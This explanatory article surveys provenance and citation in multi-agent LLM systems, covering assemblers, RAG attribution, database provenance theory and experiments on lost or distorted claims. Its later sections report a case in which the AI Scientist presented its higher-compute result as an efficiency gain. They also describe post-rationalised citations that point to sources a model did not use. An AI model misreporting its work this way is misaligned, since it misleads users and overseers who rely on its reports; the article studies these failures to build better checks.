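# Provenance and citation requirements for models that combine the outputs of several agents

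## Assemblers, sub-results and citations

A multi-agent AI system divides a task among several agents and combines their results into one output. Each agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as web search until it has a result to return. The assembler is the component that combines the results. It can be an ordinary program that pastes them together, but in many systems it is another language model that writes a new text from them.

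A model-based assembler of this sort leaves no provenance, meaning no record of which inputs a given sentence derives from. Builders who want that record can impose a citation requirement, under which the assembler must name the input that supports each claim and a program then checks the names. The methods come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an older practice in which a model answers a question from passages found by a search.

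### How the pieces reach the assembler

The orchestrator is the agent that receives the request and hands out subtasks, and in many systems it is also the assembler. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models in this role, makes the orchestrator responsible for planning, creating and coordinating the other agents, and producing the final synthesis. The orchestrator chooses each agent's role description, underlying model, tools and starting context, and the agents can then run in parallel.

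An orchestrator and its agents do not normally share a conversation. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, describes a typical arrangement. A new agent gets its own instructions and tools, the project's standing notes and one prompt from the orchestrator, but none of the orchestrator's conversation (a variant, the fork, starts with a copy of it). The agent may then read dozens of files, which stay in its own context along with every search and intermediate result. Only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. The system in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which translates mathematics into a form that a proof checker can verify, isolates its agents in much the same way.

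The agents work in separate contexts because a model can take in only so much text at once. Each can search widely and condense what it finds for a lead agent, as Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes.

An agent returns a sub-result, which the system can store under an identifier such as R1. The source document is the page, file or data from which the agent drew the sub-result. The assembler normally has the sub-result but not the source document. For example, the orchestrator's input in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) consists of the objective, evidence from prerequisite steps, the returned reports, the active assignments and the budget, but not the pages that the agents opened. The reports are also already a selection of what the agents found. In the agent system that *Context Cartography* (2026) examines, agents filter and compress what they return, and users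 have no setting to control how much. The results of several agents then sit side by side in the orchestrator's context, with no explicit mechanism to fuse them or remove duplicates.

How much provenance survives merging depends on what does the merging. In *WorkflowOps* (2026), ordinary code does it. When parallel branches of work meet, a function joins their messages end to end in labelled sections that keep each message's attribution, so anyone can find the origin of a sentence from the label above it. However, the result is a series of separate reports. When a later agent rewrites them as prose, nothing guarantees that it will keep the labels.

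Instructions to a model-based assembler often rule out stacking the agents' results one after another. The main agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has to merge all results into a single response organised by topic rather than by agent. Readers probably prefer that, but it removes the only visible boundary between different agents' material. The synthesis prompt in *Agents that Matter* (2026) supplies all the findings and asks the model to "write a direct, concise answer to the original task", but doesn't mention citations. Anthropic warns developers that the parent agent may summarise a subagent's report in its own response, and that they have to ask if they want the wording preserved.

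Orchestrators also seem to be worst at merging. Gao and colleagues had a language model grade orchestrators on splitting the task, delegating it and aggregating the results, and aggregation consistently scored lowest. Those grades measure whether the pieces form a coherent whole, not whether provenance is preserved.

Some systems keep a record only of the run as a whole. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an orchestrator for mine operations in which every answer cites the trace of agent calls that produced it. A dispatcher can see which agents ran, but if two ran and one figure in the answer looks odd, the dispatcher cannot tell from the trace which agent supplied it. A citation requirement applies to individual claims, the smallest statements in the output that can be true or false by themselves.

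### An invented example

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a user asks for a short account of a drug trial. Three agents go to work and return three sub-results:

- R1: "The trial enrolled 412 patients; 31 withdrew."
- R2: "Comparable trials lose 12% of patients."
- R3: "The maker funded the trial; the result has not been replicated."

The assembler, under instructions to cite, writes five statements:

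- S1: "The trial enrolled 412 patients [R1]"
- S2: "About 7.5% withdrew [R1]"
- S3: "This is below the 12% usual in comparable trials [R1, R2]"
- S4: "The result has been confirmed [R3]"
- S5: "The drug is approved in Europe" (no citation)

S1 repeats R1 word for word. The figure in S2 does not appear in R1, but readers can calculate it from the numbers there (31 divided by 412 is 0.075). S3 needs both of its citations because R1 gives the trial's rate and R2 gives the rate it is compared with.

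S4 contradicts R3, the text it cites. The result is unreplicated according to R3 but confirmed according to S4, yet the citation on S4 looks as credible as the one on S1. S5 violates the requirement more visibly because it has no citation, and none of the three sub-results mentions Europe or approval. The model may have produced S5 from its training data, so it could still be true, but no agent in this run returned it.

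Another fault is easy to miss because it is an omission. The maker paid for the trial, a fact that was in R3 but is missing from all five statements. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) uses the term synthesis loss when something is present in at least one agent's output but missing after the merge. This fault doesn't involve a wrong citation, because there is no claim to cite.

### What RAG contributes, and what changes

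Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced RAG as a pair of components. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors and picks the few passages whose vectors fit the question best; a generator then receives the question joined to a passage and writes the answer. With x for the question, y for the answer and z for a passage, the probability of an answer is approximately a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

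p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage.

The hope was partly about provenance, which Lewis and colleagues list among the open problems of language models. A person can inspect a passage, which nobody can do with a model's parameters. But the paper's results suggest that the retrieved passages don't always account for the output. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of those answers may have drawn on clues in the passages, and others presumably came from the generator's training. In another test, the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, and the researchers used a variant of the model to track how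 much each passage counted for each word. One passage dominated at the word "Sun". After that the passages counted more equally, and the generator could also complete the title without retrieval.

Retrieval does not produce citations by itself. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note that developers using standard RAG have to add a mechanism that refers explicitly to the retrieved documents. They define citation as inserting markers that point to the evidence, quotation as including verbatim excerpts, and attribution more broadly as linking output to its sources. Among the methods that use outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before the model writes, 18% afterwards and 4% during the writing. The remaining 20% do no retrieval because the evidence is already in the prompt. An assembler is closest to that last case, since the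 agents have done the searching and their sub-results are in its prompt.

Citations in this literature tend to be coarse. Schreieder and colleagues found that the cited unit was a whole document in 43% of studies, a paragraph in 40% and a sentence in 12%. A marker such as [R3] is also coarse, since it covers both the funding and the missing replication. A finer citation would give the span, the exact stretch of text inside the sub-result.

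The larger change is that a model writes the cited sub-result during the task, whereas a RAG passage exists before anyone asks the question. A reader who follows [R1] therefore arrives at more model output and needs a further link from R1 to the source document. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the movement of information through multi-agent systems to a game of telephone, in which facts and citations can both get corrupted at each handover.

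Hirsch and colleagues checked samples of each agent's output against that agent's own input. In AI-Q, a research system from the chip maker Nvidia, the agent that handles search results returns both verbatim snippets and model-written summaries. Mistakes appeared in 3.8% of the sampled snippets and 62.0% of the sampled summary sentences. These rates are not fully comparable, because a snippet can fail only by losing context it needs, while a summary can also fail through invention or through missing or incomplete citations. In another system, MS-Agent, only 0.9% of sampled sentences in the equivalent summaries had mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues point out that MS-Agent's summaries each cover one document, whereas AI-Q's cover everything a query returned. The two systems differ in other respects too, but the pattern suggests that a sub-result is much safer to cite when it does not itself merge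 several sources.

### Four meanings of "where did this come from?"

A reader who questions a statement may want to know whether the cited item exists, whether it supports the statement, whether the assembler used it, or whether the statement is true. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether its source exists. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that models without retrieval, such as early versions of ChatGPT, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors. An assembler, by contrast, chooses from a short list that the system holds. In the trial example, the list contains R1, R2 and R3, so a citation to R7 would be an obvious error.

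*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support, also called entailment, in a way that people can apply. A statement s is attributable to a set of source passages P, which the system has provided with it, if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. "According to R1, about 7.5% withdrew" passes this test because the definition allows for reasoning, including arithmetic. "According to R3, the result has been confirmed" does not pass.

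The test applies only to a statement that makes sense alone, and S3 does not, because it begins with "This". Rashkin and colleagues would first expand it into something like "The share of patients who withdrew from the trial, about 7.5%, is below the 12% usual in comparable trials". This kind of judgment underlies both citation recall, the share of statements that their cited texts fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute to such support.

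Whether a model used a document is harder to establish, because it depends on how the text was produced. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from its training, then look for a passage that agrees and cite it. They call this kind of citation post-rationalised. The output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also states that the presence of a citation does not show that the document influenced the statement.

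Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for the gap between support and use by adding words to passages. A model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation. They then copy four consecutive words from a sentence onto the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it, change nothing else and run the prompt again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead.

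With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, the citation followed the planted words in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which somewhat overstates the rate for the third set. Wallat and colleagues reported up to 57% from a similar test on a 104-billion-parameter model, but they scored it differently, so the results are not comparable.

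Such a probe detects a marker that follows matching words, but it does not establish where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then put the marker in the wrong place. A misplaced marker is still a problem for anyone who treats it as provenance. If R2 turns out to be mistaken and someone has to withdraw whatever depends on it, searching the output for [R2] will find the right statements only if the citations reflect which sources the model used.

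Meeting these requirements doesn't establish that a statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues expressly make no judgment about whether a statement is factual and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Wallat and colleagues note that a false statement can have a correct citation if the cited document is false. With sub-results, the error can come from either the source document or the agent's reading of it. If the trial report listed 421 patients and the agent behind R1 wrote 412, S1 would be false even though it cited a sub-result that exists, supports it and was its actual origin.

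## Theory: why a synthesising model leaves no record of origin

Some assemblers leave exact provenance. The simplest joins the sub-results end to end. A program that fills in a template such as "The trial enrolled ___ patients" takes the number from a field that the programmer named in advance. An assembler that picks one agent's answer and discards the others can store that agent's identifier with the answer. One that decides by vote, printing an answer once two of three agents agree, can list the agents that agreed.

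A database query is a more general program of this sort, and much of the theory of provenance comes from databases. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) point out in their slides *Data Provenance* that information about where data came from typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform a database. Queries are easier to deal with than hand-copying because every step is explicit.

### Where-, why- and how-provenance

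*Why and Where*, a paper by the same three researchers, distinguishes two senses of provenance. The where-provenance of a value is the location in the source from which the query extracted it. The why-provenance of a result is the source data that influenced whether the result exists.

In the trial example, S3 ("This is below the 12% usual in comparable trials") has both where-provenance and why-provenance. The 12% is copied from R2, so its where-provenance is R2. But a program would have to compare 12% with the trial's own rate before printing S3, so the statement's why-provenance also includes R1. The 7.5% in S2 has no where-provenance because it is the result of a division.

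Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain why-provenance using witnesses. A witness is a set of input records sufficient to guarantee that a given record appears in the output. In their example, a query on a travel database lists the agencies that offer boat tours. One agency, BayTours, offers two, so its entry has two minimal witnesses: the agency's own record plus one tour, or the agency's record plus the other tour. All three records together are also a witness, but not a minimal one, because removing either tour would leave the result unchanged, which a plain list of contributing records would not show.

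*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) goes further and gives an expression for how the query combined its inputs, which it calls how-provenance. Every input record gets a label. The expression multiplies the labels of two records if the query needs both, and adds them if either would do. Green and Tannen's later paper, *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, describes multiplication as joint use of data and addition as alternative use. A filter multiplies the label by 1 if the record passes and by 0 if it fails.

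A query could produce S3 by putting R1 next to R2 and keeping the pair if 31/412 is less than 0.12. The pair passes, so the expression is:

R1 · R2 · 1 = R1 · R2

Now suppose that a fourth agent had returned R4, which also gives 12% as the usual rate. S3 would then follow from R1 together with either of the others:

R1 · R2 + R1 · R4 = R1 · (R2 + R4)

If R2 is mistaken, someone can set R2 to 0 and the other labels to 1. The expression then equals 1, so S3 can stay. If R1 is mistaken instead, the expression equals 0 and S3 must be removed. Votes work the same way. If agents A, B and C all give the same answer and the rule requires two of them, the expression is A·B + A·C + B·C, and the answer still stands if any one agent is removed.

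The same expression can serve other purposes, such as counting copies of a row. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, an output row has the expression 2r² + rs, where r and s stand for input rows. If the database holds five copies of r and one of s, substituting those numbers gives 55, which matches a direct count of the output row's copies. Green and colleagues prove that this kind of substitution works for every query built from union, projection, selection, join and renaming, if the labels obey the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication (those of a commutative semiring, which need not have subtraction).

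### What happens inside a model-based assembler

Provenance labels survive a database query because each operation has a rule for combining them, but a language model has no such rules.

The assembler starts from one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence contains its instructions, the user's request and the text of R1, R2 and R3. The identifiers are tokens like any others and have no special status in the computation. With c for this context, w for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the report, the probability of the report is:

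p(y₁ … yₙ | c) = ∏ p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ; w)

Each factor in the product depends on the whole context, everything written so far and the weights. The model's successive layers mix information from different positions in the text into new vectors. The last layer turns one of these vectors into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

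At the point in S1 where the number 412 comes next, it probably scores highly because it occurs in R1, as a reader of both texts would guess. However, the model produces the number by scoring its whole vocabulary, not by a copying operation that a program could log. The vocabulary entry for 412 is the same whether the number came from R1 or from training. The output has no separate place for a source label, and at the next step the number is part of the text so far.

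Applying the database rules here would give every token the same expression, a product of the instructions, the request, all three sub-results and the weights, because every step combines everything. This would be correct but useless, since S1 and S5 would have identical provenance even though one repeats R1 and the other has no basis in any sub-result.

The original RAG system was a partial exception because Lewis and colleagues' formula has a separate term for each passage. An assembler that reads all the sub-results in one prompt has no such term for any of them.

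*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on research agents, describes the chain of inference as a pattern of activations that vanishes once the model has produced the token. The paper does not test this claim, and the activations do not have to vanish, because someone who runs a model on their own machines could save them. But that person would still have to infer each sentence's origin from an enormous number of intermediate values that do not label it.

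Content can also enter the report from outside the sub-results. S5 may come from training. If the user's request had called the drug "promising", that word could appear in the report even if no agent had found anything to justify it. The model inferred the 7.5% in S2. All of these appear as ordinary text, just as a paraphrase of R1 does.

### Reconstructing provenance afterwards

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, accept that nobody can track provenance through an unknown computation and try to reconstruct it by experiment. Adapting the idea of a witness, they define a verifiable provenance as a selection of sentences from the input that leads the same model to an equivalent answer to the same question. It is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

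Testing selections takes a lot of time and money. An input of n sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections. Even removing one sentence at a time took more than two hours per document on a dataset whose documents average 9,000 tokens, and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. Lin and colleagues' method, BLIP, first removes large blocks that seem irrelevant, then prunes the rest sentence by sentence or in growing batches. They report that the whole process costs about as much as asking the question once.

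In the queries that Green and colleagues cover, adding records can never remove a result, but a language model gives no such guarantee. Lin and colleagues took minimal sets of sentences that were sufficient for an answer, added random sentences from the same document and asked the question again. Depending on the model, the answer stayed equivalent in 88% to 94% of cases on average. In the remaining cases, the original sentences were no longer sufficient once others were added.

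The smallest sufficient selection may also be a poor explanation. Lin and colleagues point out that if the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone reproduces the answer. And if a model can answer from its training, the definition seems to allow an empty selection, even if the model took the answer from the text. Finding that some text is sufficient therefore doesn't establish that the model relied on it.

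Tracing a statement's origin is presumably harder in a report than in a single answer, because each rerun with fewer sub-results would produce a newly worded report, and somebody would have to decide which of its statements, if any, corresponds to S3.

### What an execution log contains

Most agent systems can record what happened during a run. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a standard vocabulary for such records, PROV, in 2013. It describes provenance in terms of entities (such as documents), activities (such as searches) and the agents involved. An activity uses some entities and generates others, and one entity can be derived from another.

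For the trial example, a log in this form would show that three agents each generated a sub-result, and that an activity such as "write report" used R1, R2 and R3 and generated the report. If the assembler wrote the report in a single call, there are no smaller steps to log, so the log can trace each of the five statements only to everything the assembler read. Correcting S4 from "has been confirmed" to "has not been confirmed" would leave every link in the log unchanged.

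Rasheed and colleagues distinguish action traces from claim-level links. An action trace records queries, retrieved papers and executed code. A claim-level link connects one statement to evidence and records whether that evidence supports or contradicts the statement. Their main case is the AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. It set out to reduce the computation needed for training, obtained higher accuracy using more computation, and reported the result as improved efficiency. The logs contained the code and the measurements but not the step from "more accurate" to "more efficient", which the system's evaluators had to piece together by hand.

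Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the distinction more exact in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. They define nine relations between the items in an agent's run and ask how anyone could establish each one. Four matter most here, and R3 and S4 illustrate how one can hold without another.

| Relation | Meaning | How to establish it | R3 and S4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The system supplied the item to the step | Read the log | Yes |
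| Derive | The new text is a transformation of the old | Compare the texts, or take the agent's word | Probably |
| Depend-on | The step would have gone differently without the item | Remove the item and run the step again | Probably |
| Support | The item, taken as given, justifies the claim | Have a person or a model judge the two texts | No |

R3 is the only sub-result that mentions replication, so S4 very likely derives from it, but S4 reverses its meaning. This is why Wang and colleagues treat derivation without support as a separate kind of error, and why a support check would still be necessary even if a full record of origins existed.

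They also mark how each link entered the record. The software running the agents can emit a link, someone can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. PROV has close equivalents for use and derivation, but none for support, because support depends on comparing what two texts mean.

### Logs, or the model's own word

Rasheed and colleagues report that some practitioners consider timestamped logs sufficient. Logs are useful for ruling out sources. If the log shows that R2 never reached the assembler, the 12% in S3 cannot have come from R2. But a more detailed log does not produce the missing links. Wang and colleagues argue that someone who has to audit an agent should keep logging at the level of steps and spend the money on the ability to rerun steps with inputs removed and on a fixed procedure for judging support, neither of which a log of every token would provide.

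The log becomes more detailed only if the system divides the work into smaller steps. For example, the assembler could write each statement in a separate call that supplies only the relevant sub-result. The log would then show that the call for S1 used R1 and nothing else from the agents. The call for S3 would need both R1 and R2, and some component would have to know that beforehand. Even then, the model could add something from its training.

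Rasheed and colleagues propose storing a graph that links sources to claims through intermediate reasoning nodes, with each link marked as, for example, supporting or contradicting. They would score a system on provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to sources, and on provenance soundness, the share of citations whose source entails the claim strongly enough. The graph would make an audit much easier. However, if the agent writes the reasoning nodes itself, they are its own account of what it did. They would count as declarations under Wang and colleagues' classification, and the agent could still have invented a complete path through them.

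The same objection applies to asking the model where a statement came from. The model generates its answer from the context and the weights, just as it generated the statement, and has no stored record to consult. The answer may well be right, since the model can reread R1 and see that 412 is there, but a careful outsider could make the same check. Asking also works imperfectly in practice. When Lin and colleagues asked three older models which sentences their answers came from, the sentences the models identified reproduced the answer in 52% to 74% of cases on average.

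A citation requirement is an organised way of asking the model where its claims came from. The marker [R3] after S4 is a token sequence that the assembler generated, and Wang and colleagues class such citations as the weakest kind of link. But the marker lets a checker go straight to R3 and find the contradiction, instead of comparing S4 with every sub-result.

### What a rule-based assembler would cost

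To preserve provenance, builders could use ordinary code instead of a language model to assemble the output at the last step. Where-, why- and how-provenance would then be fully available, and S5 could appear only if someone had typed it into a template.

The code needs structured input, though. R1 is a sentence, and a query needs 412 and 31 in separate fields. Either the agents fill in a form, which limits what they can report to the fields someone thought of, or another model extracts the fields from their prose, which only moves the step without provenance earlier in the pipeline.

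Conflicts between agents are a more serious cost. Suppose that R4 had put the usual withdrawal rate at 5% instead of 12%. The trial's 7.5% is below one figure and above the other. The query that produces S3 would keep the pair R1 and R2 and reject the pair R1 and R4:

R1 · R2 · 1 + R1 · R4 · 0 = R1 · R2

The program would print S3 with correct provenance, and R4 would not appear in the expression. A programmer can prevent this only by foreseeing the conflict and writing a rule for it, such as printing both figures or preferring the larger study. A rule like "print S3 unless another sub-result disagrees" involves negation, which is outside the class of queries that Green and colleagues cover. Lin and colleagues note that a minimal provenance becomes less useful once a question involves negation. That applies here because S3 would depend partly on the absence of a contrary figure, and there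 is no record of an absence to cite.

A language model can sometimes handle R4 better. It might identify that the 5% refers to much shorter trials and explain why the two figures differ, even if no one has written a rule about trial length. Or it might leave out R4 without comment, as the assembler in the original example left out the maker's funding.

The last drawback of a template is its prose. It would produce something like "Enrolled: 412. Withdrew: 31. Usual withdrawal rate: 12%." That is fine for a report that has the same form every day. But the comparison in S3 appears only if someone thought of it before the run, and with an open-ended question nobody knows in advance what the agents will return. As a compromise, a builder can have code insert the figures and quotations while a model writes the sentences around them. The inserted parts keep their where-provenance, but the words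 "has been confirmed" would still come from the model.

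## Controlled experiments on merging, relaying and naming sources

The theory explains why a model-based assembler keeps no record of origin, but not how often material disappears, changes or gets credited to the wrong source. To measure this, researchers put known text into a system and look for it in the output. Most of these experiments test only one part of an assembler's job, and most use small or older models, so the failure rates may well be higher than in the strongest systems of 2026.

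### What disappears at a merge

*AgentCollabBench*, the benchmark that uses the term synthesis loss, has 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software). In 232 of them, one agent receives a tracer, an invented identifier such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5 that agents should pass on unchanged. A program then searches each agent's output for that string.

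The score measures how deep the tracer gets. Agents that receive nothing from other agents are at layer 0, and every other agent is one layer below the deepest agent that feeds it. The formula is:

tracer durability = (deepest layer whose output contains the tracer) / (deepest layer in the task)

In a chain of four agents, the layers run from 0 to 3, so a tracer that stops at the second agent scores 1/3. If three agents report directly to one assembler, there are only two layers, so the score is either 0 or 1.

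Average scores ranged from 62.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 94.0% for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The layout of the agents mattered about as much as the choice of model:

| Layout | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT 4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 48.3% | 75.9% | 83.9% | 97.4% |
| Tree (one agent feeds several) | 49.3% | 77.4% | 76.1% | 91.1% |
| Converging (several feed one) | 20.7% | 49.4% | 64.4% | 81.7% |
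| Custom graph (with loops) | 90.4% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Layout accounts for between 7% (Qwen) and 40% (Llama) of the variance in scores. Some of this is expected, because agents in a fully connected team all hear from one another and don't have to relay anything. The designers balanced subject area and difficulty, and the association held when they drew equal numbers of tasks from each layout. But they wrote each task for one layout and didn't test it in any other, so these figures don't establish that the layout caused the losses.

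The converging layout, which includes an assembler, had the lowest score with all four models. Single handovers show the same pattern. The designers took every case in which agent A's output contained the tracer and went to agent B, and counted how often B's output lacked it. With Qwen, this happened in 3% of handovers in chains and 16% in converging layouts. The figures were 8% and 27% for Gemini, 16% and 33% for GPT, and 40% and 65% for Llama. Each percentage comes from fewer than 100 handovers, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the tracer was lost more often in converging layouts with every model.

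In half of the 180 runs with a converging layout, the tracer did not reach the end. In 47 of these 90 failures, at least one incoming report contained the tracer but the merged output did not. In 21 others, the tracer survived the merge and a later agent dropped it. In the remaining 22, it never reached the merging agent, nearly always because the agent that knew it had not put it in any message. No citation rule for the merging agent can fix those 22 cases, because none of the reports it received contained the tracer.

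In one of the 47 merge failures, three agents reported to a fourth, which wrote a plan for a data pipeline. One report contained the tracer DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS, which stood for two rules: keep raw data for 97 days and replace personal details with coded values. The finished plan covered data intake, cloud deployment and processor load, but did not mention the 97 days or the personal data. In another case, a tracer labeled a "Critical Security Constraint" limited where software images could come from, and the merging agent still left it out of an otherwise complete configuration file.

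The designers' explanation is that a merging agent discards constraints that only one of its inputs carries. This is plausible and resembles what happened to the maker's funding in the trial example, which only R3 mentioned. However, the benchmark doesn't vary how many inputs carry the tracer. The average number of inputs per agent also had almost no correlation with the score (r = −0.07), although one might expect information from a single report to be lost more often when there are more reports. Perhaps an agent merging several reports into one document has to leave things out and sometimes chooses badly.

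The scoring program searches for the exact identifier, so it would count a plan that said "keep raw data for 97 days" without the code as a loss. The designers checked for this and reported that no word of the identifier appeared in any of the 47 merged outputs. But they also reported finding fragments such as "registry", which is a whole word within one of their identifiers. The check therefore seems to have treated each identifier as one long word, in which case it could not detect a paraphrase. Some of the 47 losses may be less serious than they appear, though in the two cases above the requirement itself was missing.

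None of this required the agents to cite anything. A citation requirement could catch some losses if a program also listed the sub-results that no statement cites. That would probably not have helped in the data pipeline case, because the plan could have cited the same report for something else.

### Passing a claim along a chain

In a chain, each agent has only one input, so nothing competes with it for space. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tests how repeated rewriting affects claims by passing them through five agents in a row. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and were all labeled "not enough info", meaning the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one but received no evidence to check the claims against.

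The models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. In some runs, all five agents used the same model. In others, the claim passed through Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Granite 3.3 in that order. In half of the runs, the agents passed on plain text. In the other half, each agent received a record containing the claim, its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return all of these in a structured format.

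Cao and Dou used a small model to test whether each output entailed the original claim and whether the claim entailed the output. If each entails the other, the two are equivalent. If only the output entails the claim, the agent has added something, as when "31 patients withdrew" becomes "31 patients withdrew because of side effects". If only the claim entails the output, something is missing, as in "some patients withdrew". Contradictions and outputs that have lost the claim altogether are two separate categories. Cao and Dou set the threshold for entailment at a probability of only 0.30 because that best fitted 145 labelled examples.

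After the fifth agent, the outputs fell into these categories:

| Relation to the original claim | One model, plain text | One model, with record | Mixed models, plain text | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
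| Drifted or lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

The mixed chain looks much worse than the single-model chains in plain text, but most of the loss happened at the fourth agent, Mistral, where the share of equivalent outputs fell from 79.27% to 41.60%. Because the order of the models never changed, it's impossible to tell whether Mistral was the cause or whether any model in fourth place would have done badly with the same input.

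The improvement with the record is very large, and copying may explain most of it. Cao and Dou do not print the prompts or specify whether the claim field held the original wording at every stage or the previous agent's version. Either way, each agent received a field containing the claim and had to return one. At the first three stages of the mixed chain, the measured distance in meaning between output and original was 0.000, which suggests that the models repeated the claim almost word for word. The plain-text agents had a different task, writing summaries.

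Cao and Dou did not test a chain with a claim field but no status, source, evidence or history, which would be needed to show what the provenance itself contributes. They leave the effect of the separate components to future work. The result is still useful to a builder, since a chain that copies claims exactly is better than one that rewrites them, whatever the reason. But it isn't good evidence that models handle a claim more carefully because they know where it came from.

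Agents did not always pass on the complete record, even when they kept the meaning of the claim. Cao and Dou counted a record as complete if the output was in the right format, had the correct history, and repeated the status, source and evidence that the agent had received. In the single-model chains, between 84.32% and 93.57% of outputs passed, depending on the stage. In the mixed chain, the first three agents passed at least 99.67% of the time. Mistral then kept the meaning of the claim in 95.80% of its outputs but the complete record in only 64.60%.

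Each check compares an agent's output with that agent's own input, so the 99.93% rate at the last stage of the mixed chain shows only that the fifth agent copied what it received, not that lost records were recovered. The record stayed complete throughout in at most 64.60% of runs. A builder who checks provenance only at the end of a pipeline could likewise miss a break in the middle.

When an assembler combines two claims with different sources into one sentence, it also has to determine which sources the new sentence needs, a problem that doesn't arise in a chain. It can't just copy either claim's record. In the trial example, S3 needs both R1 and R2. Cao and Dou name branching pipelines as future work.

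They also cite a related experiment, *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi et al., 2026), which tracked claims from agent to agent and found that hallucination scores could fall even as factual accuracy dropped slightly. A text can therefore seem to contain fewer hallucinations after several rewrites without being more accurate.

### Asking a model for its sources

A simpler way to get provenance is to let the model write its answer and then ask it which parts of the input the answer came from. Lin and colleagues scored such replies by their own standard, under which provenance is verifiable if the selected text reproduces the answer. A second model judged whether differently worded answers were equivalent, and models in this role agreed with human labels about 94% of the time.

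For the test, Lin and colleagues numbered the sentences of each document and gave the model the question, the answer and the text. They asked for the numbers of the sentences that contributed to the answer, then put the same question again with only those sentences as input. They did this for 500 pairs of questions and documents from each of five collections, including research papers (Qasper), contracts (CUAD) and biomedical abstracts (PubMedQA). For comparison, they also let a retriever pick the 10% of the text most similar to the question. The selected text reproduced the answer this often:

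| Who selected the text | Qasper | NL_DEV | HotpotQA | CUAD | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 68% | 65% | 59% | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 77% | 79% | 71% | 76% | 74% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 41% | 37% | 61% | 55% | 68% | 52% |
| Retriever, top 10% | 78% | 69% | 55% | 62% | 49% | 63% |

Lin and colleagues write in summary that roughly half of the models' selections failed. That fits Gemini 2 Flash, but GPT-4o failed only about a quarter of the time. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the retriever, which never saw the answer, beat all of them on research papers, although a tenth of a long paper is a lot of text for a person to check.

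A selection can fail even when it includes the sentence with the answer. The model may have left out an earlier sentence that explains an abbreviation, so the selection doesn't make sense by itself. A reader who wants to check the answer then has to go back to the document, much as they would if the selection were wrong.

The opposite mistake is to accept a source that does not support the answer. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the question is when a scientific paper was published. The correct year is on the paper itself, but it also appears in the reference list as the date of another work. Given only that reference, the model returns the correct year, so the reference passes as verifiable provenance.

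Searching for the sentences avoids failed selections because it continues until the selected text reproduces the answer. To reduce computation, BLIP first cuts the text into about 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and the answer. It can then add blocks from the top of the ranking until they reproduce the answer, or start with about half of the blocks and narrow the range by repeated halving.

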